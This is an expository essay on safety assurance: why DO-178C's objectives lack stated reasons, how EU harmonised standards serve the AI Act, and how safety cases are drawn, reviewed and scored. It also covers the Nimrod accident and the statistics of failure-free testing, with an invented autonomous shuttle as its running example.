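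In an early sorting of the 71 objectives for Level A, Holloway placed 21 in the main argument and 36 in the confidence argument, and treated 14 as context. A program may be correct even if the tests never ran some of its statements, but there is less reason to believe it is. In the finished argument, every difference between Level B and Level A is a matter of confidence. Developers make the same basic claims about Level A software as they would at Level B, but support them with more test coverage and more independent checks.

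### Why so many reasons came out empty

Holloway and Graydon needed a warrant for each step of the argument. For the step about high-level requirements, their warrant was in effect that showing the requirements to be compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable is sufficient for Level D. This restates the step without giving a reason to accept it. They repeatedly wrote warrants like this, which they call trivial.

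The researchers could have guessed at better warrants, but they had a rule against speculation, and a practical reason for it. Members of the DO-178C committee had tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Nearly all agreed that the objectives were needed, but they agreed little about why, and even less about why a given objective belonged at one level and not another. A guessed warrant would have given every reader something to object to, and the researchers thought the project would probably not have survived its first outside review.

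The gap exists partly because the committee borrowed heavily from normal software engineering and referred readers to the public literature for the reasons. An objective with a trivial warrant may therefore still be useful. People can be right to insist on version control even when they disagree about which accidents it prevents. But without agreement on that, they have no agreed way to decide when a project could do without it or when it needs something more.

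### Six observations

Holloway and Graydon made six observations about the completed argument. The first is that it relies on the separate safety process, which also assigns the software's level. If that process wrongly assigns Level D to software that could destroy an aircraft, the developers are more likely to introduce a critical error and miss it. The second is that the argument relies on the system requirements. A team that follows DO-178C faithfully but starts from bad requirements will implement those bad requirements correctly. Adopting DO-178C alone would therefore be a mistake in industries where software developers write their own requirements.

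The third observation concerns the documents used as evidence, such as test records and requirements specifications. DO-178C lists six qualities they should have, including completeness, but no objective requires anyone to show directly that the requirements are complete. The researchers therefore had to assume that the documents have these qualities. The fourth observation is that warrants are difficult, and perhaps often impossible, to discover after the fact. Holloway and Graydon suspect that both gaps help explain why applicants find some assessors more demanding than others.

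Their fifth observation is that nobody can judge the detailed arguments in the abstract. For example, why three findings about the high-level requirements are enough at Level D but Level C requires three more depends on what is in a real project's documents and how much confidence that project needs. This supports the FAA's long-standing practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

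The sixth is that replacing the list of objectives with one built on explicit arguments seems feasible. The FAA was already working on this with *overarching properties*, a minimal set of properties that an acceptable product must have. Later versions name three properties. *Intent* means that the behaviour the developers have defined is the behaviour people want. *Correctness* means that the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the product beyond the definition does no unacceptable harm. An applicant would have to argue that a product has each property, and so supply the warrants that DO-178C leaves out. In 2018 the properties were still in draft, and Holloway and Graydon expected them to become an optional route to approval if the effort succeeded.

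### Other attempts to recover an argument

The MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, had tried something similar with DO-178B and two other standards in 2005. Its top claim for DO-178B was that the developers had taken the document's considerations into account, and each chapter supplied a claim below that. As Holloway describes it, MITRE translated the text into diagrams with as little interpretation as possible. Because the top claim is only about compliance, such a diagram can show that a developer complied but not why complying makes an aircraft safer.

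Researchers at the University of York and the British company QinetiQ asked when a developer may replace a test with something else, such as a mathematical proof. To answer this, they had to work out what the tests were supposed to establish, and they produced arguments for some of DO-178B's testing objectives. Warrants matter in everyday engineering because a developer who doesn't know what a required test is for cannot tell whether a substitute is as good.

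ISO 26262 is the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. In *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, from McMaster University in Canada and a Toyota research centre, looked for rules that would turn its clauses into claims and evidence. One rule reverses the order of the work. The standard requires developers to define the product, plan the safety work, analyse the hazards and then write a safety concept. In the argument, the claim about the safety concept comes first and rests on the claim about the hazard analysis, which rests on the claim about the plan, and so on. The rule applied to 63 percent of the standard's core requirements.

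Another rule covers conclusions that need several supporting claims. ISO 26262 grades a hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation, and how well people could control the outcome. The claim that the grade is correct therefore rests on three claims, one for each estimate. The warrant is plain because the standard defines the grade by those factors. Reversing a sequence of tasks doesn't produce such a warrant, because it shows only that one task came before another and leaves open whether the earlier one was done well enough.

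Chowdhury and colleagues report that they found no requirement that did not fit their template. Their most revealing rule applied to only about 1 percent of the requirements. A claim that developers have dealt with all hazards is worth little unless they have found them all, so the team also requires a claim that best efforts would have revealed any others. Developers must support this claim with arguments about how thorough the search was, what it found and how expert the searchers were. The team added that reason itself because it judged that a safety argument needs one there.

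### The case for prescriptive standards

The strongest evidence for DO-178B and DO-178C is the safety record of the aircraft. In 2012 Holloway wrote that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software error, and that software had helped prevent many. Ground proximity warning systems, for example, depend heavily on software and had nearly eliminated accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground.

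Six years later, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The software broadly met its requirements. The accidents show that correct software gives little protection when the safety assessment and the requirements are wrong. They do not show that DO-178C fails to produce correct software.

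A list of objectives also has the practical advantages of a fixed limit on risk, because applicants know in advance what the authority will ask for and all face the same requirements. It also preserves lessons from past projects that a small team would otherwise have to learn for itself. DO-178C is less rigid than its critics suggest, since it leaves developers free to choose their methods. Assessors still differ, however, so applicants are not treated entirely equally. When a rule has no stated reason, each assessor has to decide how much evidence will satisfy it.

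### The case against them

The objection to relying on the safety record is that nobody knows what produced it. Airline software has been used alongside other precautions, including separate safety assessments, backup equipment, trained pilots and designs that change slowly. There is no comparable fleet whose software developers did not follow DO-178B, so the record can't show how much the standard's objectives contributed. Holloway, who considers the standard a success, argues that if people do not know the reasons for past success, they cannot accurately predict whether it will continue.

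Adler and Klaes describe how compliance with a standard might stop standing in for safety. An auditor can check every document a standard requires without anyone stating why those documents demonstrate safety. This does no harm as long as the assumptions behind the standard still hold. One such assumption was that safety functions are fairly simple, like a light barrier that shuts down a machine when someone reaches into it. A mobile robot that steers around people has to perceive them and predict where they will go. If its makers apply the old list of documents, the auditor will find nothing missing, because the list doesn't cover the assumption that has failed. Software that learns from data fits the assumptions even less well.

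Habli and colleagues compare confidence in the process with confidence in the product. The work a standard prescribes produces evidence that may not bear on what the software has to do in a given product. They still see value in a rigorous process, because it gives people good reason to trust the test results and proofs it produces. But they want to add an explicit argument about the product, which starts from each safety function and explains why the evidence is strong enough for it. Developers could then choose the work needed to support that argument. On this view, the standard and the written argument complement each other, and the standard mainly supports confidence in the evidence.

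The comparison gives different results for different parts of a system. For conventional airline software, decades of service are better evidence than any argument researchers have reconstructed, and replacing DO-178C with newly written arguments could easily make things worse. The shuttle's door controls are a similar case, provided someone has done the safety assessment that such standards assume. The pedestrian detector has no such record, so if its makers borrow a list of objectives from another kind of software, the authority should ask them why meeting those objectives would show that the detector is safe enough.

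### When the law supplies the reason

European product law makes compliance with certain standards a legal basis for accepting a product. Legislators write broad requirements, and standards organisations work out the details at the European Commission's request. A standard becomes a *harmonised standard* once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the *presumption of conformity*, authorities must then presume that a product made to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still act against a product that proves dangerous, but it has to show what is wrong. The maker does not have to explain why the standard is adequate and may not know the reasons.

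The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses this method for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The act requires, among other things, risk management, suitable data, human oversight and an "appropriate level" of accuracy. A maker cannot test a system against the word "appropriate", so the standards matter a great deal. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the act, explains that a system that follows them is presumed to conform.

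The maker of a high-risk system must carry out a *conformity assessment* under Article 43 before selling it. For most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, the maker assesses its own system and declares that it complies, much as American car makers do. The maker of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may do this only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications in their place. Otherwise it must go to a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state. A biometrics standard would therefore let its users avoid an outside examination as well as giving them a presumption of conformity, which makes any weakness in it more serious.

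AI in products that already need approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product, with the AI requirements added. The shuttles would follow neither route, because the act leaves the approval of road vehicles and aircraft to existing sector laws. The Commission must take the AI requirements into account when it adds to those laws.

Most of this had not yet taken effect in late 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for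 the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to let companies have the standards before the duties begin.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* calls it the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI. It is a process standard, covering how a company organises its work. A company could follow it fully and still produce a recruitment system that rejects good applicants, so the standard cannot by itself support a presumption that the system is accurate enough.

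The development of the other standards is now disputed. On 27 November 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions, called for more openness in how these standards are developed. NASA spent more than five years looking in DO-178C for the reasons its requirements were thought sufficient, and mostly did not find them. That experience suggests that the committees drafting the AI standards should publish their reasons for thinking each requirement sufficient, including the points on which members disagreed. They can still do so easily while the people who took part remember.

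## How a safety case is built and reviewed

A developer can meet every objective in DO-178C even if no one has written down why those objectives are enough. A safety case requires the applicant to supply that reasoning and the authority to decide whether to believe it.

British regulators adopted safety cases partly because prescriptive rules had disappointed them. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount that a British committee on safety at work found in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. The rules also took so long to make that they were often out of date when they came into force. Under the system that followed, operators had to assess their own risks, choose their own controls, commission independent audits and revisit all of this as circumstances changed.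 The approach later spread to offshore oil and gas, railways and defence, and to some cars and medical devices.

Many definitions describe a safety case as a "compelling" argument. Holloway and Graydon object that this makes the verdict part of the definition. An applicant can submit a safety case that turns out to be wrong or incomprehensible, and the authority needs a name for the document before anyone has judged it.

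### Drawing the argument

Two notations for safety arguments are widely used. Researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, drawing on Toulmin's work. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, now maintains it, and the club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. The examples here come from the invented shuttles.

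| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, as a full sentence | The shuttle can stop within 10 metres from 30 km/h |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the lower claims support the higher one | Argument over each step in avoiding a collision |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Report of the braking tests |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information needed to interpret a claim | Map of the route |
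| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | The operator withdraws the shuttles when it snows |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing a claim or strategy | European test scenarios also assume braking at 6 m/s² |

Arrows with solid heads run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, because then a claim would support itself.

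A common mistake is to leave out steps between claims that seem obvious to the writer but that the reader needs. SCSC gives the example of a factory press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe, and the claim directly beneath it is that a cage surrounds the motor and drive belts. The reader can't follow this until the writer adds the missing steps: the argument deals with each known hazard in turn, one hazard is that the machinery traps an operator's hands, and the cage prevents that.

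A justification can also leave the real reason unstated. In one of the standard's examples, the justification for an argument based on safety integrity levels is that a recognised standard permits it. That is honest, but if the recognised standard contains no explanation of why its levels are adequate, the safety case has the same gap.

The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the British consultancy Adelard. Its diagrams contain claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe five standard kinds of step, called blocks, which Adelard's researchers identified by studying real safety cases:

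- *Decomposition* divides a claim into parts, for instance one for each section of the route.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as the shuttle on the test track for the shuttles in service.
- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise.
- *Calculation* derives a value or proves a result.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to the evidence for it.

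Each block can have a *side claim*, which states the condition under which the step is valid. For the substitution above, the side claim would be that the shuttles in service have the same brakes, tyres and software as the one on the track.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, finds that CAE emphasizes justifying each step, often at length, while GSN emphasizes the overall structure more. Rushby also complains that neither notation fully defines what its symbols mean, so two readers may interpret the same assumption differently. A well-drawn diagram can also present a bad argument, and SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

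### A small argument for the shuttles

A real safety case for the invented fleet would have hundreds of claims. This fragment deals with one hazard:

**Claim 1.** The shuttle does not strike pedestrians on the route.

- *Context:* The route is the one on the town's map. The shuttle travels at up to 30 km/h, by day or under street lighting. "Does not strike" means no more often than the acceptance criterion allows.
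- *Assumption:* The operator withdraws the shuttles in snow and thick fog.
- *Strategy:* Argue over each step in avoiding a collision.

**Claim 2.** The detector recognises any pedestrian in the sensors' view up to 20 metres away.

- *Evidence:* Results from 40,000 recorded street scenes.

**Claim 3.** The shuttle starts to brake within half a second of recognising a pedestrian in its path.

- *Evidence:* Timing measurements and an analysis of possible faults.

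**Claim 4.** The brakes slow a fully loaded shuttle at 6 m/s², even on a wet road.

- *Evidence:* Track tests.

At 30 km/h the shuttle travels about 4 metres in the half second before it brakes and about 6 metres while braking, so it needs about 10 metres to stop. The detector works at twice that distance. This argument relies on an unstated assumption, even though it looks sound.

### Kelly's review

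In 2007 Tim Kelly, who helped to develop GSN at York, published a method for reviewing such arguments. It has four steps, each harder than the one before, and the GSN standard adds an audit of the evidence. A certifier who finds a serious problem at one step can stop and send the case back.

The certifier first works out what the argument is. When a case is written as ordinary prose, this can take several rounds of comments, and SCSC compares it to "industrial archaeology". Working out the argument in the shuttle fragment takes a few minutes.

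The certifier next checks the form of the argument for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and evidence that supports no claim. Software can do some of this work. The shuttle argument passes these checks.

The third step is to ask whether the applicant has said enough for anyone to judge the argument. Here the certifier would want to know whether "pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter, someone in a wheelchair, or a person who has fallen in the road. The applicant should define the term in the context before the review continues, because the test results may look good only under a narrow definition.

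In the fourth step, the certifier attacks the argument. SCSC lists six weaknesses to look for, and the shuttle argument could have any of them:

- *Coverage:* The 40,000 scenes may include few wet nights.
- *Dependency:* If the applicant also offers simulation results, the simulator may use the same recordings, in which case the two kinds of evidence share the same flaws.
- *Definition:* The conditions may be so narrow that the claim is useless to the town. SCSC's example is a system that is safe on Tuesdays.
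- *Directness:* A record of how carefully the programmers worked says little about whether this detector recognises a child.
- *Relevance:* The brake tests may have used an earlier version of the software.
- *Robustness:* If the shuttle only just stops in time, a small error in one measurement could overturn the conclusion.

The certifier should tell the applicant which of these is the problem, since "insufficient argument" gives the engineers nothing to work on.

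The certifier should also check whether the conclusion could be false even if every premise is true. Suppose a child runs out between two parked vans, 6 metres in front of the shuttle. The detector recognises the child at once, braking starts half a second later, and the brakes work perfectly, but the shuttle still hits the child at about 25 km/h. The argument relies on an unstated assumption that every pedestrian comes into view at least 10 metres ahead.

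The applicant could limit the shuttle to 20 km/h beside parked vehicles, which shortens the stopping distance to just over 5 metres. The safety case would then need a new claim that the shuttle recognises parked vehicles and slows down for them, with new evidence to support it. Alternatively, the town could ban parking on the route, but the argument would then rely on drivers obeying the ban. Neither measure protects someone who steps out 3 metres ahead of the shuttle, so the applicant must estimate how often that happens and compare the remaining risk with the acceptance criterion.

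Kelly's method includes looking for such cases, but the certifier has to think of them. SCSC acknowledges that finding what an argument leaves out takes extensive knowledge of the field. For example, someone who has stood outside the school at half past three is more likely to think of the parked vans than someone who has only read the file.

Finally, the certifier audits the evidence, checking that the reports exist and support the claims they are cited for. Several mistakes in the first report are a reason to trust the others less. The certifier also checks who produced the evidence, whether competent people reviewed it, and whether the tools that generated it are reliable.

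### Defeaters

The doubt about the child between the vans is a *defeater*, a doubt that would, if true, invalidate a step of the argument. It is an *undercutting* defeater because it challenges the reasoning without disputing the premises. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. If a shuttle hit a dummy pedestrian during a trial, the record of that trial would rebut claim 1.

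Engineers have always had such doubts, but they usually settle them in conversation and don't record them in the file. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues propose recording defeaters in the argument itself, together with the answer to each. A later reviewer can then see which objections the applicant considered and need not start from scratch. They held two workshops at which people from the UK Ministry of Defence and outside experts looked for defeaters in draft arguments for autonomous systems. One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false.

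*Eliminative argumentation* bases confidence in a claim mainly on removing reasons to doubt it. The engineers list reasons why the claim might be false and try to eliminate each one with evidence. They might report that they have eliminated seven doubts out of ten. This isn't a probability that the claim is true, because the three remaining doubts may be trivial or may include a serious one, such as the parked vans. The count also depends on which doubts the engineers think of, so a team that lists only two and eliminates both gets a perfect score.

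The search for undercutting defeaters also has no natural stopping point, because a critic can nearly always imagine another one. SCSC therefore advises reviewers to use judgement. For example, a certifier can reasonably demand an answer about parked vans on a street where vans park every day, but not about pedestrians falling from balconies.

### Separating safety from confidence

Many safety cases mix claims about the system with claims about the evidence. That the detector recognises pedestrians is a claim about the shuttle, while that qualified people labelled the test scenes is a claim about the evidence. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues argue in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that mixing the two leads to long, rambling arguments in which writers include material "just in case" and reviewers miss the gaps.

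They propose two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system that bear directly on how a hazard arises or how the design controls it. The reasons for trusting it go into a confidence argument, like the one that Holloway and Graydon drew for DO-178C. The links between them, called *assurance claim points*, mark three kinds of places where the safety argument asserts something without defending it:

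- where claims support a higher claim, the writer asserts that together they are enough;
- where the argument cites context, such as a list of hazards, the writer asserts that it is the right list and is free of errors;
- where the argument cites evidence, the writer asserts that it is trustworthy and supports the claim.

At each point, the confidence argument must show that there are grounds for the assertion, that the engineers have identified the remaining gaps in their knowledge, and that those gaps are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an *assurance deficit*. In the shuttle's brake tests, for example, the testers may have used a different software version, departed from the procedure, or tested only new brake pads. Each gap is also a place where engineers might find evidence against the assertion. If nobody has tested worn pads, a test could strengthen the argument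 or defeat it.

The separation matters most for the list of hazards. A typical safety argument claims that the system is safe because the design controls every hazard, and states the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. Hawkins and colleagues instead treat the list as context and attach a claim point to it, so the applicant has to explain who drew it up, how, and what they might have missed.

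A sceptic may ask what justifies the confidence argument itself. Hawkins and colleagues would keep justifying it until no reasonable observer could deny that the evidence supports the claim. Deciding when that point is reached means judging how people would react, so two certifiers may stop at different points.

### Assurance 2.0

If the premises of a deductive argument are true, its conclusion must be true, whereas the premises of an inductive argument only make its conclusion likely. SCSC regards safety arguments as generally inductive and warns reviewers against pursuing an "unattainable deductive argument". Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's in London, and John Rushby have developed a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its aim as "indefeasible confidence" in safety or other critical properties, meaning that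 no credible new information would change the assessment.

This approach uses CAE blocks and requires the claims beneath each step to entail the claim above it, provided the side claim is true. The shuttle argument fails this test because the claims about detection, timing and braking do not entail that the shuttle stops in time. Adding the side claim that every pedestrian comes into view before the shuttle is within its stopping distance brings them much closer to entailing it. When the engineers try to make the step deductive, they have to write down this assumption, which the reviewer found by thinking of parked vans.

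The uncertainty remains, but it is now in a statement that somebody can check by walking the route, rather than in the reasoning. Rushby (2020) accepts in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* that people can have only well-justified belief, not full knowledge, that a system is safe.

Evidence still calls for judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate what evidence is from what it means. "The detector recognised the pedestrians in 39,990 of 40,000 scenes" reports a measurement. "The detector recognises pedestrians on the route" is the useful claim, and the applicant must justify the move from one to the other. To judge how well the evidence separates a true claim from a false one, they suggest a measure such as

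log [ P(E | C) ÷ P(E | not C) ]

where C is the useful claim and E is the measured result. P(E | C) is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true. Suppose all the scenes came from sunny days. A good detector would pass the test with a probability of 0.99, but a detector that fails at night might pass with a probability of 0.9. The ratio is 1.1 and its logarithm is close to zero, so passing says almost nothing. If the engineers add enough night scenes to cut the second probability to 0.01, the ratio rises to 99. These probabilities are invented, and in practice experts would have to estimate them, but the formula makes people ask whether a bad detector would have passed too.

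In Assurance 2.0, reviewers examine the logic and the defeaters before anyone calculates overall confidence. Less dangerous systems may have weaker evidence, but their arguments must still be logically sound. The main benefit for a certifier is that disagreements are easier to locate. The drawbacks are more work for the applicant and, on a large system, a very long list of side claims. Engineers could also satisfy the rule with little effort by writing a side claim so broad that it assumes the conclusion, such as "nothing else can go wrong". The certifier therefore has to read the side claims at least as carefully as the main ones.

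### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

An authority must approve or refuse a system, and a figure for confidence in the top claim would make that decision easier. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods for calculating one. Five used Bayesian belief networks (diagrams of linked probabilities), six used separate measures of belief, disbelief and uncertainty or similar ways of combining evidence, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results stayed plausible.

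They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable.

One method rates how sufficient the evidence is on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence for all of them, and the safety claim scored 0.801. They then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, with a sufficiency of 0.05. The score fell only to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable, although one uncontrolled hazard can kill people even if the design controls the other twenty well. Next they relabelled nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The score dropped to 0.079 and the argument became unacceptable, so the result depended on how the hazards were grouped.

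Another method gave 90 percent confidence in safety when the analyst was 99.9 percent sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86 percent when the analyst was only 0.1 percent sure. A third method used four questions about the record of hazards, such as whether a different person had checked it and whether there was information on the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence could have earned top marks, because the question about competence required only that the information exist.

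Graydon and Holloway point out that nobody has shown these methods to be accurate on average. They accept that the methods could be, despite failing in extreme cases, as supporters may argue any method does. Only two of the methods had been tested empirically. In one test, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about the method, and 13 of them then agreed in a survey that it would make assessments more accurate. The other test was an experiment that used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters and to check its results. Graydon and Holloway conclude that there is "no plausible justification" for relying on such a method to decide which critical systems to deploy.

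Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of the bad results come from using one calculation for everything. Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject the argument with the worthless evidence before calculating anything, because one of its claims is unsupported. For the incomplete list of hazards, their new method gives much more sensible results by multiplying the confidence in the main claims by the confidence in the side claim. If confidence in the main claims is 90 percent, overall confidence is 89.9 percent when confidence in the side claim is 99.9 percent, and 76.5 percent when it is 85 percent.

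They have also abandoned their own earlier method for most purposes. That method multiplied the confidence in all the claims beneath a step or, more cautiously, added up the doubts and subtracted the total from 100 percent. With twenty claims at 95 percent each, multiplying gives a confidence of 36 percent and subtracting the doubts gives zero, so almost any large argument would score badly, however good it was. The new method treats claims differently depending on whether they cover separate parts of a problem or independently support the same point.

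This deals with most of the counterexamples, but it doesn't provide the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. The inputs are still experts' estimates, and a certifier needs to know whether two teams given the same shuttle file would arrive at similar figures. Until someone shows that they would, the numbers are better suited to comparing parts of one argument than to deciding on approval. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the method only as an additional tool. A team could use calculated confidence to see that the brakes have taken up most of the budget while the evidence on hidden pedestrians remains thin, and could act on that without trusting the exact figures.

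### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister whom the government appointed to investigate, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers".

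The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes a passage saying that work on the Nimrod safety case was fatally undermined by a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved had therefore assumed what the safety case was supposed to test. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the work became a documentation exercise and so failed to identify the potential for a catastrophic fire.

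Kelly's second step would not have caught this, because the circular reasoning was in people's minds and the step looks for it in a diagram. An analyst who already believes that an aircraft is safe has little reason to trace where leaking fuel would go.

Haddon-Cave's review recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. It proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" and judging them by six principles, which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" means that the people who run the system should do the thinking. Risktec adds that the military had introduced safety cases only in 2002 and that other industries had also struggled with them at first. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had already warned that safety cases were meant as "an aid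 to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

This is a fair defence of the method, since nothing in the Nimrod case suggests that a checklist would have made the same people more curious. But the defence is limited, because a structured argument and an independent adviser did not protect the crew. A shorter document would have been easier to check, though it could have contained the same assumption. A certifier might do better to ask what the safety case changed. If years of analysis have identified no new hazard and led to no change in the design or its maintenance, either the system was remarkably good to begin with or the analysts were not really looking for hazards.

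### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) for encouraging *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe and to explain away the rest. An engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will be especially prone to it. Leveson argued that safety analysis should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

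The objection applies to good engineers as well as careless ones. A team often writes its claims early in a project, before the evidence exists, and then looks for evidence to support them. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) warns that such claims can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" unless the planned tests are broad enough to produce counter-evidence. A shuttle team that starts with the claim "the detector recognises pedestrians at night" is likely to work on improving the test score, and less likely to look for cases that would refute the claim, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat near a broken street lamp.

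Defenders of safety cases have largely accepted this criticism and changed their practice. The 2021 version of GSN added symbols for challenges and counter-evidence. Hawkins proposes a method of looking for ways a system may be unsafe, and argues that a better process will help more than new notations or tools. SCSC suggests that a company's internal reviewers take the role of the authority and ask what they would find unconvincing. Rushby treats the bias as a problem for any evaluation that depends on human judgement.

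That last point has some merit. A team working through the 71 objectives of DO-178C also hopes to pass and can choose convenient tests. A written argument at least gives an opponent something specific to attack. But the symbols for counter-evidence will go unused if the only people who could fill them in are trying to meet a delivery date. The best response to Leveson's criticism is therefore to have people who gain nothing from approval search for defeaters, and to give them enough time and access to do it.

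### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has good direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Leveson complained in 2011 that most of the literature explained how to write them or offered opinions about them, but did not test them. Graydon and Holloway mention two obstacles to testing them. Accidents are rare, so researchers would need a long record to compare safety cases with what happened later, and most safety arguments are confidential.

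As with DO-178C, the cause of a good safety record is hard to isolate. If accidents fell after an industry adopted Britain's system, the reason could be the audits or the new controls rather than the written argument. The Nimrod had one bad safety case and one fire, which is too little evidence to tell how often safety cases fail or how many fires others have prevented.

Evidence on how people review arguments is a little better, though it comes from small studies. In an experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students rated short arguments on a five-point scale, then rated the same arguments again later. The two ratings typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 point. The raters were not certifiers and the arguments were fragments, but a one-point difference could separate approval from refusal. It would be inexpensive to repeat the experiment with professional assessors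 and a complete safety case.

Supporters of safety cases therefore have to rely mainly on reasoning. When the argument is written out, a reviewer can more easily find the missing assumption about parked vans and can object to a specific step. Authorities could help settle the question by giving researchers access to old safety cases, including those of systems that later had accidents, to check how often the safety case had listed the hazard that killed people.

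## What testing and past operation can prove

The most direct way to find out whether the shuttles kill people would be to run them for a long time and count the deaths. A long enough record without a death would be evidence about the shuttle as a whole, including anything overlooked in its safety case, but the length required is a problem.

### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose that a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Its chance of running t hours without failing is then e^(−rt). To rule out a rate of r or worse, the engineers run the test until a system that bad would have had only a small chance, 1 − C, of getting through it:

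e^(−rt) = 1 − C, so t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

C is the confidence level. At 95 percent, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the test takes about 3 ÷ r hours.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence | Time for the invented fleet of 50 shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 2 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 200 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 20,000 years |

The middle row is the European Union's indicative figure for deaths, and the last row is aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition. If the shuttle fleet runs for a year without a death, that rules out only death rates above 2 per 100,000 hours, which is 200 times the European figure. If someone dies during the test, the fleet needs about 47 million hours instead of 30 million to demonstrate the European figure, which would take about 316 years.

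"95 percent confidence" means that a system with the unacceptable rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is easily misread as a 95 percent chance that the system is good enough. To say that, the assessor also needs an opinion about the system formed before the test.

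Two papers made this problem well known in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a flight computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, over a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. By their reasoning, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for some period without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting as long again.

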